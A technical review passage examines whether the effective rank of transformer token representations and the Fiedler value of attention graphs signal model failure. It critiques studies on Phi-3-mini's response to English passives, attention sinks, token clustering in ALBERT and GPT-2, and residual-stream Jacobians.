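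In eight trained models from five families, the participation ratio settled at about 117, which is 2 to 8% of the 1,536 to 5,120 available dimensions. With the extreme tokens removed, it changed little from layer to layer. This percentage is far below the 90% that Wang and colleagues found, because the participation ratio gives more weight to the largest directions and a single document varies less than a large collection of texts.

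The researchers then replaced the trained weights inside the blocks with random ones, in 156 combinations of model, method and scale. With small random weights, most networks drifted towards collapse, with a low participation ratio. With large ones, most drifted towards noise, where documents were hard to tell apart despite a high participation ratio, so a high dimension can also be a bad sign.

Even a model in the intermediate range may not work. Before any training, the deep layers of Pythia-1.4B were already in the region that trained models occupy. They were outside it at step 256 and back inside by step 512. Song and colleagues had to look at changes between layers to tell the untrained network from the trained one. The change at one layer partly carried over to the next only in untrained networks. The fully trained Pythia-1.4B also had a participation ratio of about 27 rather than 117.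 It was given shorter inputs than the other eight models, which may account for some of the difference, but a threshold based on those eight would have misclassified it.

All eight of those models work well, so comparing them can't show whether rank predicts which of two working models is better. Kulkarni and colleagues studied models that vary more in quality. After controlling for all the training settings, they found that the effective rank of the last-token representations had a correlation of −0.12 with loss on ordinary text and 0.12 with loss on computer code, neither distinguishable from zero. After fine-tuning on mathematical web pages, the correlation was −0.31, so models with higher rank tended to have somewhat lower loss in that case.

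The relationship may be stronger in larger models for the unembedding matrix. With the same kind of control, the correlation between the matrix's effective rank and the loss was 0.02 among the 4-million-parameter models and −0.48 among the 75-million-parameter models. Each size has only 18 models, and the researchers warn against firm conclusions.

In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) tested whether such measures predict a specific ability in 26 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. The encoders had to match pictures by which shape was in which position, while the colours changed so that they gave no help. An encoder that records only which shapes are present fails this task.

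Accuracy had a correlation of 0.10 with the participation ratio of the image vectors and 0.11 with the share of variance outside the top direction. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero. Barlow Twins, the best encoder, scored 44.6% with a participation ratio of 11% of its dimensions. One version of CLIP had a slightly higher ratio, 14%, but scored 12.6%.

Chung and Kim had more success with the effective rank of the encoder's Jacobian, which had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy. The formula is the same, but it counts the directions in which an image's vector moves when the image changes, rather than the directions in which the vectors of different images spread.

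Much of that correlation comes from the three encoders with the highest Jacobian rank, which are also the three most accurate. They are the only ones built on ResNet-50, an older design. Without them, the correlation in the published scores falls to about 0.46, so the architecture may explain some of the apparent effect.

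## Attention-graph connectivity in trained models

On short sentences, a language model that works well can have a Fiedler value (λ₂) from about 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the model, the language and the wording. Far fewer researchers have measured λ₂ in trained models than have measured effective rank. Much of the work on ordinary text comes from one author, Noël, who has also built error detectors from the same measures. Noël's most striking result is a sharp drop in λ₂ when one family of small models processes English passive sentences. But some other models in the same data always have a λ₂ that low.

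### The drop on English passives

In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël (2026) compared how 12 models from the Phi, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families process active and passive sentences in ten languages. A passive such as "The book was written by the man" reverses the order of the participants, so the model has to use "was" and "by" to identify who did what. Noël expected this to be hard for models trained heavily on code and synthetic textbooks, since reordering code usually changes what it does.

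The main result for each model and language is λ₂ for passive sentences minus λ₂ for active ones, averaged over layers 2 to 5, where Noël expected models to process syntax.

In Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, λ₂ at layer 2 was about 0.90 for active English sentences and 0.14 for passive ones. The passive value fell to 0.08 at layer 3 and recovered to 0.56 by layer 6. Averaged over layers 2 to 5, λ₂ was 0.62 lower for passive sentences than for active ones, and 0.64 lower in the later Phi-3.5-mini. In the nine other languages, the difference between active and passive sentences in Phi-3-mini was at most 0.06. In the six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in the full comparison, it was at most 0.05 in every language, including English.

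The dative shift ("gave the man the book" for "gave the book to the man") and moving an adverbial phrase to the front also lowered λ₂ in Phi-3-mini, to about 0.29. Questions with words such as "what" raised λ₂ by 0.06. Noël concludes that the model handles structures common in formal logic well but has a routing failure on passives.

The drop occurs only in the early layers of a 32-layer model. From layer 7 onwards, λ₂ is between 0.69 and 0.88, so the later layers may still pass on information that the early layers did not.

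### Which Laplacian gives 0.90

*Spectral Archaeology* gives the formula for the unnormalised Laplacian, which cannot produce these values. In a model with a causal mask, Fiedler's upper bound limits that Laplacian's λ₂ to n/(2(n − 1)) for n tokens. For a ten-token sentence the limit is 0.56, well below 0.90.

Noël probably used a normalised Laplacian instead. Noël's 2025 voice study, which made the same comparison in 20 languages, lists the random-walk normalised Laplacian as its default. The PyPI page for Noël's software, *Spectral Trust Framework*, gives typical values of about 1.0, which also fits a normalised version. The choice affects what a high value means, because attention to a single token produces a much higher value when the Laplacian is normalised.

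### Low λ₂ in working models

If a low λ₂ meant failure, several of these models should be bad at English in general. The table shows λ₂ for active English sentences and how much it changes for passive ones.

| Model | λ₂, active English | Change for passives |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.25 | about 0 |
| Phi-2 | 0.20 to 0.30 | about 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.90 | −0.76 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.88 | −0.74 |
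| Phi-4 | 0.30 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.85 | −0.01 |

The changes for Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini are larger here than the averages above because they are for layer 2 alone.

Qwen2.5-7B has a λ₂ of about 0.12 for active English sentences, slightly below the 0.14 that Noël calls catastrophic in Phi-3-mini. Although Qwen2.5-7B's λ₂ is about 0.70 in other languages, Noël describes the low English value as a stable way of processing the language, not a fault. Phi-4, the largest and newest of the Phi models, has a λ₂ of 0.30 in English. Phi-3-mini is therefore unusual for how much its λ₂ changes rather than how low it gets.

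Noël attributes the change to Phi-3's training, which moved from mostly code towards multilingual chat, and suggests that Phi-4 solved the problem. Microsoft also changed other things between versions, including model size, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Noël acknowledges that confirming the explanation would require training identical models on different data.

Two further comparisons also show that a low λ₂ does not always mean failure. Eight models trained to follow instructions had an average λ₂ of 0.383, against 0.472 for six base models, although developers use instruction training to make models more useful. In the second comparison, Phi-4 was given 30 sentences in three forms, and average λ₂ was 0.78 for Japanese script, 0.25 for the same Japanese in Latin letters, and 0.25 for English translations. The meaning was the same in all three, so λ₂ depended on how the text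 was written. Noël thinks λ₂ falls as a text needs more tokens to express the same content, though the number of tokens also affects λ₂ directly.

### Step-by-step prompting

Asking a model to reason step by step gave the lowest λ₂ of any condition Noël illustrates, about 0.02, along with excellent perplexity. Noël argues that the model no longer needs well-connected attention because it can read the intermediate steps from the text. If this is right, a low λ₂ is compatible with good predictions. The illustration uses a single sentence, so it is weak evidence either way.

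Noël's voice study had found a different pattern when it compared four ways of prompting Phi-3.5-mini on 95 transitivity problems, which require inferences such as "A is taller than C" from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C". The λ₂ column gives the distance from the average in standard deviations.

| Prompt | Accuracy | λ₂ relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 69.5% | +0.46 |
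| Plain question | 60.0% | +1.29 |
| Brief notes at each step | 27.4% | −1.43 |
| Several branches of reasoning | 25.3% | −0.31 |

The two more accurate prompts had an above-average λ₂, which Noël takes as a sign that successful reasoning keeps the graph connected. But the plain question had a higher λ₂ and lower accuracy than the step-by-step prompt, and of the two less accurate prompts, the one with the higher λ₂ was again the less accurate. With only four prompts, which also differ in length, the evidence for a link between λ₂ and accuracy is weak.

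### Removing attention heads

To find out what produces the high λ₂ in Phi-3-mini, Noël removed parts of the model. Removing layer 2 lowered λ₂ for active sentences to about 0.14, the level for passive sentences. Noël then calculated which heads in that layer had the most influence on λ₂ and named three as especially important. Removing the ten most influential heads resulted in a λ₂ of 0.15, compared with 0.20 when ten random heads were removed.

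These tests identify which heads affect λ₂ without showing that λ₂ affects the model's reading performance. λ₂ is computed from the heads' attention weights, so removing the heads with the most influence on it should lower it. The small gap between 0.15 and 0.20 also suggests that much of the effect comes from removing any ten heads.

The voice study had removed heads less selectively, taking out the first eight in each of layers 2 and 3. This lowered the average λ₂ of the early layers by only 0.007 in Phi-3-mini and raised λ₂ by 0.045 in Qwen2.5-7B. The eight heads removed from layer 2 included only one of the three that Noël later singled out, so both results can be correct.

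Noël also limited attention to a window of a single token, and perplexity rose to 368. This is direct evidence that the model needs information from other tokens. But the restriction removes nearly all communication between tokens, so the result doesn't show whether a λ₂ of 0.14 is harmful.

### Steering λ₂ back up

The most direct attempt to repair the model used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's token representations as it runs. Noël subtracted the average layer-2 representation of passive sentences from that of active ones and added a fraction of the difference at layer 2, with 0.2 working best.

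| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Reduction | Lost λ₂ restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.41 | 34.75 | 9.5% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 113.02 | 90.93 | 19.6% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 130.98 | 95.93 | 26.8% | 1.3% |

In Phi-3-mini, steering restored 36% of the lost connectivity (the abstract gives 38%) and lowered perplexity by 9.5%. Perplexity fell by two to three times as much in Mistral and Llama, where λ₂ had barely dropped and steering restored almost none of the loss. The improvement in Phi-3-mini is therefore weak evidence that the drop in λ₂ had been harming the model.

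Noël proposes that steering repairs a broken connection in Phi-3-mini but strengthens existing pathways in Mistral and Llama. A simpler explanation is that the steering vector lowers perplexity in all three models for the same reason, unrelated to λ₂. The data don't rule this out, because whatever lowered perplexity in Mistral and Llama could also have lowered it in Phi-3-mini.

To check where the fault lies, Noël added the same vector at layer 20 of Phi-3-mini, and perplexity fell by only 2.08%. Noël takes this as proof that the fault is in layer 2, but the vector came from layer-2 representations. Representations change a great deal over 18 layers, so the vector might do little at layer 20 in any model. A random vector of the same length, added at layer 2, would be a better control.

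The benefit also varies between tests. In a second set of measurements, the reduction for Phi-3-mini was 6.8%. Across a wider group, steering improved perplexity by an average of 1.5% in instruction-tuned models and worsened it by 14% in base models.

### A correlation that depends on English

Noël also compared the change in λ₂ with how much harder passive sentences were for each model, measured by the increase in average negative log-likelihood per token. Negative log-likelihood is higher when the model assigns a sentence a lower probability. Across ten languages, the correlation for Phi-3-mini was −0.976, so passives were harder where λ₂ fell more. Noël concludes that λ₂ directly tracks the model's ability to process the sentences.

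This correlation is due almost entirely to English. Phi-3-mini's λ₂ changed by −0.62 in English and by between −0.06 and 0 in the other nine languages. In Noël's published figures, the gap between English and the rest accounts for 99% of the variation in the λ₂ changes. If English passives were also unusually hard for the model, the correlation would be close to −1 even if λ₂ were unrelated to difficulty among the other nine languages. Recalculating the correlation without English would show whether any relation remains.

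In the other two models, where no language stood out as much, the correlations were weaker, at −0.627 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.143 for Llama-3.2-3B. The 95% confidence interval for Llama runs from −0.62 to 0.41, so the data are compatible with no relation.

The voice study reports the same three correlations and confidence intervals, but for 20 data points instead of ten, and for Llama-3.2-1B instead of the 3B model. Different data are very unlikely to produce results identical to three decimal places, so at least one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

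### Conflicting figures

Other figures also conflict, some of them in ways that affect the main result:

- The main text of *Spectral Archaeology* gives 200 sentence pairs per language, and an appendix gives 20.
- The example of a matched pair is not matched. "The author translated the account" is paired with "The account had been evaluated by the electrician", which has a different verb, a different person and a different tense.
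- The drop at layer 2 of Phi-3-mini is 0.76 in the main results but 0.18 for ordinary passives in a robustness test. In the same test it is 0.13 for sentences with long noun phrases and 0.24 for sentences with an added clause.
- Phi-2's λ₂ for English is between 0.20 and 0.30 in one table, which Noël labels fragmented, and 0.94 in another, which Noël labels competent.
- The paper finds no collapse in Phi-4. PyPI's page for the software advertises a complete one, with λ₂ falling to zero on passives that have a long phrase after "by".

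The voice study also estimated the main effect for the same model and layers. The change in English was −0.446, and −0.444 when Noël repeated the test with up to 50 paraphrases. French was the only other language with a noticeable change, −0.134, but the French value in the later paper is −0.02.

In all of these tests, λ₂ falls when Phi-3-mini processes English passives, but the size of the drop at layer 2 varies by a factor of about four. If many pairs are as badly matched as the printed example, some of the drop could come from differences in wording or length. Noël has published the code, so other researchers could check this.

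### High λ₂ without communication

In the earlier star example, λ₂ is high even though every token attends only to the first. The unnormalised value is 0.5 for any sequence of three or more tokens. With the normalised Laplacian, which Noël seems to have used, it is 1. Completely even attention without a mask also has a normalised λ₂ of 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish between attention to every token and attention to only the first.

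A star graph with weaker edges shows how this could affect Noël's results. If every token after the first gives a share s of its attention to the first token and the rest to itself, λ₂ is s/2 for the unnormalised Laplacian and s/(2 − s) for the normalised one.

| Share of attention to the first token | λ₂, unnormalised | λ₂, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
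| 25% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 15% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The normalised values for 95%, 25% and 15% match the 0.90, 0.14 and 0.08 that Noël measured in Phi-3-mini. In this example, λ₂ falls by more than 90% even though the tokens after the first never attend to one another. A drop of that size could therefore result solely from weaker attention to the first token.

Phi-3-mini cannot have behaved exactly like this example. Attention entropy rises in the example as the share falls from 95% to 25%, but in Phi-3-mini it fell from 1.13 for active sentences to 0.25 for passives, so attention became more concentrated. Noël suggests that tokens attended more to their immediate surroundings, which would fit both changes. The event would then also be a case of attention entropy collapse, which researchers can detect without building a graph.

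To test whether ignoring the direction of attention distorts the results, Noël used two Laplacians designed to account for direction. The results stayed within 15% of the originals. However, both give a pure star the same score as the corresponding undirected Laplacian, 1 or 0.5, so this check could not have revealed the problem.

### Attention sinks in real models

Real models have star-like attention. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, describe attention sinks as reference points that let a model relate its tokens to one another. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they found that the marker at the beginning of the text is the single dominant sink, typically receiving 30 to 40% of a token's attention. In Qwen2.5 and Phi-2, several tokens act as sinks, including commas and common words such as "the", and each receives 10 to 15%.

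Ruscio and colleagues trace the difference to how the models encode position. Llama and similar models rotate each token's query and key vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position, starting from zero at the first token. They argue that this lack of rotation gives the first token a special status. The argument is incomplete, because position affects attention scores in this scheme only through the distance between two tokens. Adding the same number to every position would rotate the first token too, but leave all the scores unchanged.

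Their measurements are more useful here than their explanation. They built attention graphs from 500 scientific sentences from Wikipedia, keeping only links above a chosen weight. They then compared the Fiedler value with degree centralisation, which measures how much the links concentrate on one hub. The table gives the correlation between the two.

| Minimum weight for a link | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
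|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.78 | −0.74 |
| 0.05 | −0.13 | −0.36 |
| 0.10 | +0.59 | +0.22 |

A more dominant hub goes with lower connectivity when the cutoff is low and higher connectivity when it is high. This is likely because a low cutoff keeps many weak links between ordinary tokens, and a stronger sink takes attention away from them. A high cutoff removes most of those links, so the sink holds the graph together, as in the star graph.

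Ruscio and colleagues treat the sign change as characteristic of models with several sinks, but Mistral and Gemma also show it. The Fiedler values they report for these models, roughly 7 to 20, are far too high for a graph weighted by attention, so their graphs probably give every link above the cutoff the same weight. The values are therefore not comparable with Noël's, whose graphs keep every link at its full weight.

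Sinks might still explain some of the differences in λ₂ between the models Noël tested. Llama and Mistral have one dominant sink and a high λ₂ in English, while Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 have several weaker sinks and mostly low values. But Qwen2.5-7B has a λ₂ of about 0.70 in other languages, so the type of sink can't be the whole explanation. Recalculating λ₂ without the first token would show how much it depends on the sink.

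### Number sequences in Llama

Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) made that change for a different purpose in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, which adapts Noël's measures to study how models continue a series of numbers. They left out the start marker, rescaled each token's remaining attention to sum to 1, and used the normalised Laplacian. They thank Noël for discussions but are from other institutions. They did not compare active and passive sentences, and no other independent group seems to have repeated that test.

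The main model was Llama-3.2-3B, tested on ten kinds of sequence, with 20 examples of each, at lengths from 100 to 2,000 tokens. One kind was constant, six repeated with periods from 2 to 64, and three were chaotic, meaning they followed a fixed rule but never settled into a repeating pattern. Most came from the formula xₜ₊₁ = r·xₜ(1 − xₜ), where the value of r determines whether the sequence repeats or is chaotic.

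With enough context, λ₂ was lower for chaotic sequences than for constant or repeating ones. For sequences with long periods, λ₂ at first behaved as it did for chaotic sequences, then as it did for repeating ones. It declined initially, then began to rise at 300 tokens for a period of 32 and at 400 tokens for a period of 64. Each number takes two tokens, so by then the model had seen the 32-number pattern four or five times and the 64-number pattern about three times. When Bao and colleagues shuffled the numbers, the differences between the kinds of sequence became much smaller, so λ₂ depended on the order of the numbers and not only on which ones occurred.

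In the chaotic sequences, tokens formed several tightly linked groups, most of them covering one continuous stretch of the series. This is mild fragmentation, but it may be a sensible way to read such a series, because distant values help little in predicting the next one. The measures also differed between kinds of sequence for which the model's prediction errors were nearly the same, so a lower λ₂ did not reliably go with worse predictions. Bao and colleagues leave open whether the structure of the attention graph helps the model continue a sequence.

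The overall trends were similar in larger and smaller Llama models and in two other model families. In a preliminary comparison of inputs of equal length, ordinary text and computer code produced more localised attention graphs than the number sequences did. A warning threshold set using number sequences could therefore flag normal English.

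## Both numbers measured in the same models

The most direct joint measurements of effective rank and the Fiedler value (λ₂) come from a series of LessWrong posts on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT. In ALBERT, λ₂ rose as the effective rank fell. This is expected from repeated averaging, because well-connected tokens become alike sooner, but it fits poorly with the idea that dimensional collapse and fragmentation are two signs of the same failure.

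### Tokens as points on a sphere

The posts test a theory from *A mathematical perspective on transformers* (Geshkovski et al., 2023). The theory scales every token's vector to length 1, so each token is a point on a sphere. Each layer moves every point towards a weighted average of all the points. The weight between two tokens is proportional to exp(βc), where c is their cosine similarity and β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. The query, key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged, so attention can only pull tokens together.

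With enough layers, all the tokens merge into one point. Geshkovski and colleagues expect that for large β, the tokens first quickly form several clusters, which then merge slowly. They call these clusters metastable, meaning long-lived but not permanent. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) point out that the original proof of clustering describes infinitely many layers. The published version of their paper, *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2025), analyses how the intermediate clusters arise and persist. Most of this theory assumes that every token can attend to every other, but *Clustering in causal attention masking* extends it to models with a causal mask.

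The theory implies values for both effective rank and λ₂, for example if 450 tokens with β = 5 form equal clusters, each made up of identical tokens.

| Arrangement of the tokens | Effective rank | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| All at right angles to one another | 450 | 0.75 |
| 50 clusters at right angles | 50 | 0.25 |
| 2 clusters at right angles | 2.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 clusters with a cosine similarity of 0.5 | 1.93 | 0.15 |
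| 2 clusters with a cosine similarity of 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.76 |
| All identical | 1 | 1 |

The effective rank falls throughout, while λ₂ falls and then rises. As clusters form, tokens attend mostly within their own cluster, and the attention graph nearly splits. As the last clusters approach each other, attention evens out and the graph becomes well connected again. In this example, both numbers are low only while a few distinct clusters remain.

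### The models and the texts

*Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, the first post in the series, tests whether trained models follow this course. It covers four sizes of GPT-2 (12 to 48 layers), BERT, and two sizes of ALBERT. ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can run for more passes than it did in training. The post tests ALBERT-base, trained with 12 passes, and ALBERT-xlarge, trained with 24, for up to 48 passes.

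The controls were an ALBERT-base and a GPT-2 Large with random weights. The eight texts had between 23 and 512 tokens and included a Wikipedia article, a letter from 1861, a French novel, Python code and mathematical notation. A string of repeated full stops was another control.

For each layer, the author calculated the effective rank of the token vectors and the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The author also looked for clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance, and calculated the Fiedler value from the attention weights of each head.

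### What happened to the token vectors

*Part 1* gives these approximate results for the vectors:

| Model | Share of pairs above 0.9 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, run well past 12 passes | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, up to 48 passes | below 0.30 | above 55 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.87 to 0.97 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 to 0.16 | 5 to 55 |
| ALBERT-base, untrained | 1.0 by layer 3 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
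| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 0.75 | not given |

At its normal 12 passes, ALBERT-base had almost no pairs above 0.9. The author concludes that the architecture tends towards collapse by default and that training produces weights that counteract it. In an earlier version of the post, the author had reported that the untrained model did not cluster at all, so the control changed the main conclusion.

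Two of the theory's predictions held in the trained models. Clusters formed in every model, and they persisted over runs of layers. The author also saw a fast stage followed by a slow one, but withdrew the figures for how far apart the two stages were, because the method counted a fully collapsed model as a very long-lived set of clusters.

Another prediction is that under pure attraction, an energy defined as the suitably scaled sum of exp(βc) over all pairs of tokens can only increase. In every trained model, on every text and at every β tested, this energy fell by more than 0.1% at some layer, so some tokens must have moved apart. The author suspects that the value matrices caused this, since they can push tokens away from each other, as they do in the two-token example by Wu and colleagues.

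The results for the untrained models are less clear. *Part 1* reports that the energy fell at some layers of the untrained GPT-2 Large on most texts, but the follow-up post, *Transformers resist their own architecture*, describes a steady rise.

A theorem of Geshkovski and colleagues predicts faster collapse when vectors contain more numbers, but it assumes query, key and value matrices that leave vectors unchanged, so it makes no prediction about trained ones. The author still considers the theorem falsified because ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048 numbers per vector, had not collapsed after 48 passes, while ALBERT-base, with 768, collapsed by about 24.

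The author instead proposes that the largest eigenvalue of the value matrix sets the speed. The supporting calculation for ALBERT-xlarge is wrong, because ln 0.9 / ln 1.278 is −0.43 rather than the stated 75 passes.

### Two very different effective ranks

The follow-up reports an effective rank of about 250 for the trained models, including GPT-2 small, for which *Part 1* gives 1.6. The difference most likely comes from vector length. A few very long vectors can bring the effective rank of the raw vectors close to 1, and the follow-up doesn't specify whether the vectors were scaled to length 1 first.

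An effective rank of 250 doesn't show that GPT-2 small avoided collapse in the sense of cosine similarity, because tokens that point in nearly the same direction can also have that effective rank. For example, if 450 vectors of length 1 all have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another, their effective rank is 250. Their stable rank is 1.05, so only the stable rank would show the collapse, as in the earlier example of a single wide layer.

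The follow-up's comparisons within one model are more reliable than its absolute numbers because they use the same formula throughout. In the trained GPT-2 models, the effective rank dropped in the first few layers, later rose slowly, and dropped again at the end. In ALBERT-base, it rose, levelled off, and began to fall after about 12 passes, the depth used in training. In the untrained models, it collapsed early.

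### What happened to the attention graphs

Before calculating λ₂, the author balanced each attention matrix with Sinkhorn normalisation, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until each one sums to 1. The columns do not normally sum to 1, because some tokens receive far more attention than others. The author then made the matrix symmetric, formed the normalised Laplacian, and averaged λ₂ over the heads.

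In *Transformers resist their own architecture*, trained ALBERT had a much lower λ₂ than untrained ALBERT. λ₂ rose only when the model ran for longer than it had in training, and the effective rank fell at the same time. This resembles the last rows of the theory table, where merging clusters lower the rank and raise λ₂. In this model, the attention graph was fragmented during normal operation and stopped being fragmented when the rank collapsed.

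Trained GPT-2 also had a lower λ₂ than untrained GPT-2. In the trained model, λ₂ dropped in the early layers and then rose steadily through the later ones, while in the untrained model it stayed high and flat.

The author interprets a low λ₂ as a sign that tokens attend mainly to their own group, but another result in the follow-up makes this doubtful for GPT-2 Large. In the later layers, about half of the tokens belonged to no cluster, and these received almost 90% of the attention. The weakly connected parts of the attention graph therefore can't simply be the clusters found among the vectors. The author suggests that much of this attention may go to a token in a fixed position, such as the first, which would make that token an attention sink.

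*Part 1* includes a more direct test, which compares λ₂ with the number of clusters at each layer. If attention follows the clusters, λ₂ should be lower in layers with more clusters, and the author set a rank correlation below −0.4 as the criterion. The post reports the match between attention and clusters as a partial finding, limited to models without a causal mask.

A high λ₂ is still ambiguous after balancing. If every token in an unmasked model distributes its attention in the same way, the balanced matrix is uniform and λ₂ is about 1, even if 99% of the attention went to one sink. The author also notes that a model may have a high value because it never formed separate groups or because its groups merged.

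The classification of individual heads excludes layers with an effective rank below 10, because λ₂ automatically approaches 1 after a collapse. This prevents collapsed layers from distorting the classification, but it also removes the layers where both numbers might have been low.

### Why the author suspended the GPT-2 result

In GPT-2, every head seemed to split the tokens into separate groups on every text. The author first took this to be a fixed property of the trained weights, but then suspended the result because the causal mask alone could produce it.

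With a causal mask, the only possible balanced matrix is one in which every token attends only to itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1. After balancing, the first column must also sum to 1, so no other token can put any weight on the first. The second token can then attend only to itself, and the same argument applies to every later token. The resulting graph has no links between tokens, so λ₂ is 0 whatever the model has learned.

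Suppose there are only two tokens, and the second divides its attention equally between itself and the first. Each round of balancing reduces the share it gives to the first, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on towards zero. Because the share shrinks slowly, a program that stops after a fixed number of rounds may still report a λ₂ above zero. The paper's code also replaces the zeros above the diagonal with tiny positive numbers, which changes the final result.

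The author proposed two checks. The first subtracts the λ₂ of a masked model with perfectly even attention from each real head's λ₂. But if balancing runs to completion under a strict mask, this baseline and every real head have a λ₂ of 0, so the difference is 0 for every head. If balancing stops early, the difference depends partly on when it stops. The second check adds a causal mask to BERT. Complete balancing would force BERT's λ₂ to 0 as well, so this check could confirm the problem but couldn't support the GPT-2 result.

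The same problem affects the follow-up's comparison of trained and untrained GPT-2. Both models have the causal mask, so the difference between them may reflect how quickly balancing proceeds rather than how attention connects the tokens. Noël's method avoids this problem because it has no balancing step. The ALBERT comparison also avoids it, since ALBERT has no causal mask.

### A bottleneck without token mixing

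*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) also combines effective rank with a graph, but neither measurement concerns the tokens of a text. The paper studies Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and three training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, using 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

Like Everett, they applied effective rank to a Jacobian, but theirs was the Jacobian of a layer acting on one token's vector. They multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers and computed the effective rank of the product from its squared singular values. The result is roughly the number of directions in which a small change to the vector entering the first layer still noticeably affects the vector leaving the last.

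In Llama, this number was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma, it was 5.9 over 42 layers. Training creates much of this bottleneck, since in OLMo the value for the whole network fell from about 326 before training to 42 at the end of pretraining. That is a factor of about eight, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as two orders of magnitude.

This bottleneck comes from how the layers transform a single vector, not from attention making tokens alike. To calculate each Jacobian, the researchers passed the last token's vector through the layer on its own, so it could attend only to itself.

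They traced it further by separating each layer's Jacobian into its eigenvalues, which describe how much the layer stretches, shrinks or rotates certain directions, and a remaining part, which describes how some directions feed into others. When they removed the remaining part from Llama's layers, the effective rank of the whole product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Doubling that part lowered it to 2.5. The same changes made almost no difference in untrained OLMo.

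### A graph of coordinates, not tokens

The graph in this study has one node for each coordinate of the token vector, so 4,096 nodes in Llama and OLMo. The researchers linked each coordinate to the 20 others whose values correlated most strongly with its own, positively or negatively, across the 1,000 samples. They then looked for communities, which are groups of coordinates with strong links among themselves, and found between 6 and 87 per layer.

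This graph is built without attention weights, and it describes a whole dataset, whereas an attention graph describes a single text. The network's coordinates could be correlated, and so form communities, even if no token attended to any other. The communities are therefore not evidence of whether information can pass from one part of a text to another.

Fernando and Guitchounts then compared coordinates that link several communities with coordinates that have links only within one. In trained OLMo, the layers responded more strongly to small changes in the coordinates that link several communities. This difference was statistically significant in none of the 32 layers before training, 14 at an intermediate checkpoint, and 24 at the end of training.

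Llama had the same pattern in 16 of its 32 layers. In Gemma, it appeared in only 4 of 42 layers, and 13 had the reverse. The direction depended on how symmetric the Jacobian was. Responses were stronger in layers where it was nearly symmetric and weaker where it was far from symmetric.

The communities came partly from the architecture. In untrained OLMo, they accounted for more of the Jacobian's variation than random groups did at every layer, and by the largest margin of any model tested. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend including an untrained model in any study of this kind. The GPT-2 result supports the same recommendation for attention graphs, though an untrained control is useful only if the method leaves something to measure.

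### The four combinations

Effective rank and the Fiedler value can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. The table lists the best example of each combination and any connection with worse output.

| Effective rank | λ₂ | Example | Connection with worse output |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | untrained ALBERT, briefly, before it collapses | not tested |
| High | Low | trained ALBERT at its normal depth | none; this is how the model normally works |
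| Low | High | trained ALBERT run for too long; untrained ALBERT after collapse | likely, from other experiments |
| Low | Low | the stage with a few clusters in the theory | not tested |

Low effective rank and low λ₂ are both warning signs, but of the possible combinations, the two together have the weakest evidence in real models. GPT-2 small appears to have both, based on the figures in *Part 1*, but a few long vectors could explain its effective rank of 1.6, and the mask could explain its low λ₂.

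The evidence connecting low rank and high λ₂ with failure comes mainly from networks that Hofmann and Mäder collapsed by weakening the skip connection. Those networks predicted badly, and their near-uniform attention implies a high λ₂, although Hofmann and Mäder did not calculate it. The same combination probably occurs in healthy models too. For example, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found compressed middle layers in healthy models, and the strong attention sinks in those layers would raise the normalised λ₂.

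For ALBERT, the link between the two numbers and the model's output is an inference. *Transformers resist their own architecture* says a fully collapsed model should produce only one or two repeated tokens. Identical final vectors would give the same prediction at every position, but the post measures the vectors and the attention, not the predictions, and *Part 1* explicitly limits its claims to internal geometry. Running ALBERT for twice its trained depth might also damage its predictions before the vectors merge. Recording accuracy and both numbers after each extra pass would show which change comes first.

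## Tests as detectors of wrong answers

A low effective rank or Fiedler value (λ₂) does not reliably mark a wrong answer. In tests on mathematical proofs, λ₂ tends to be lower when the proof is invalid, but across several answers to the same question, effective rank is higher when the model is wrong. The highest accuracies come from studies that chose the measure, layer or threshold using the same data they reported results on.

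A detector usually flags an output as wrong when a measurement falls on one side of a threshold. Moving the threshold to catch more errors also produces more false alarms, so researchers often report the AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. The AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random wrong output than to a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

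### Graph measures on formal proofs

Noël ran the main test of λ₂ in *Geometry of Reason*, using 454 proofs of competition problems from the MiniF2F benchmark. The proofs are in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models generated the 300 invalid ones. Noël then ran each proof through seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families.

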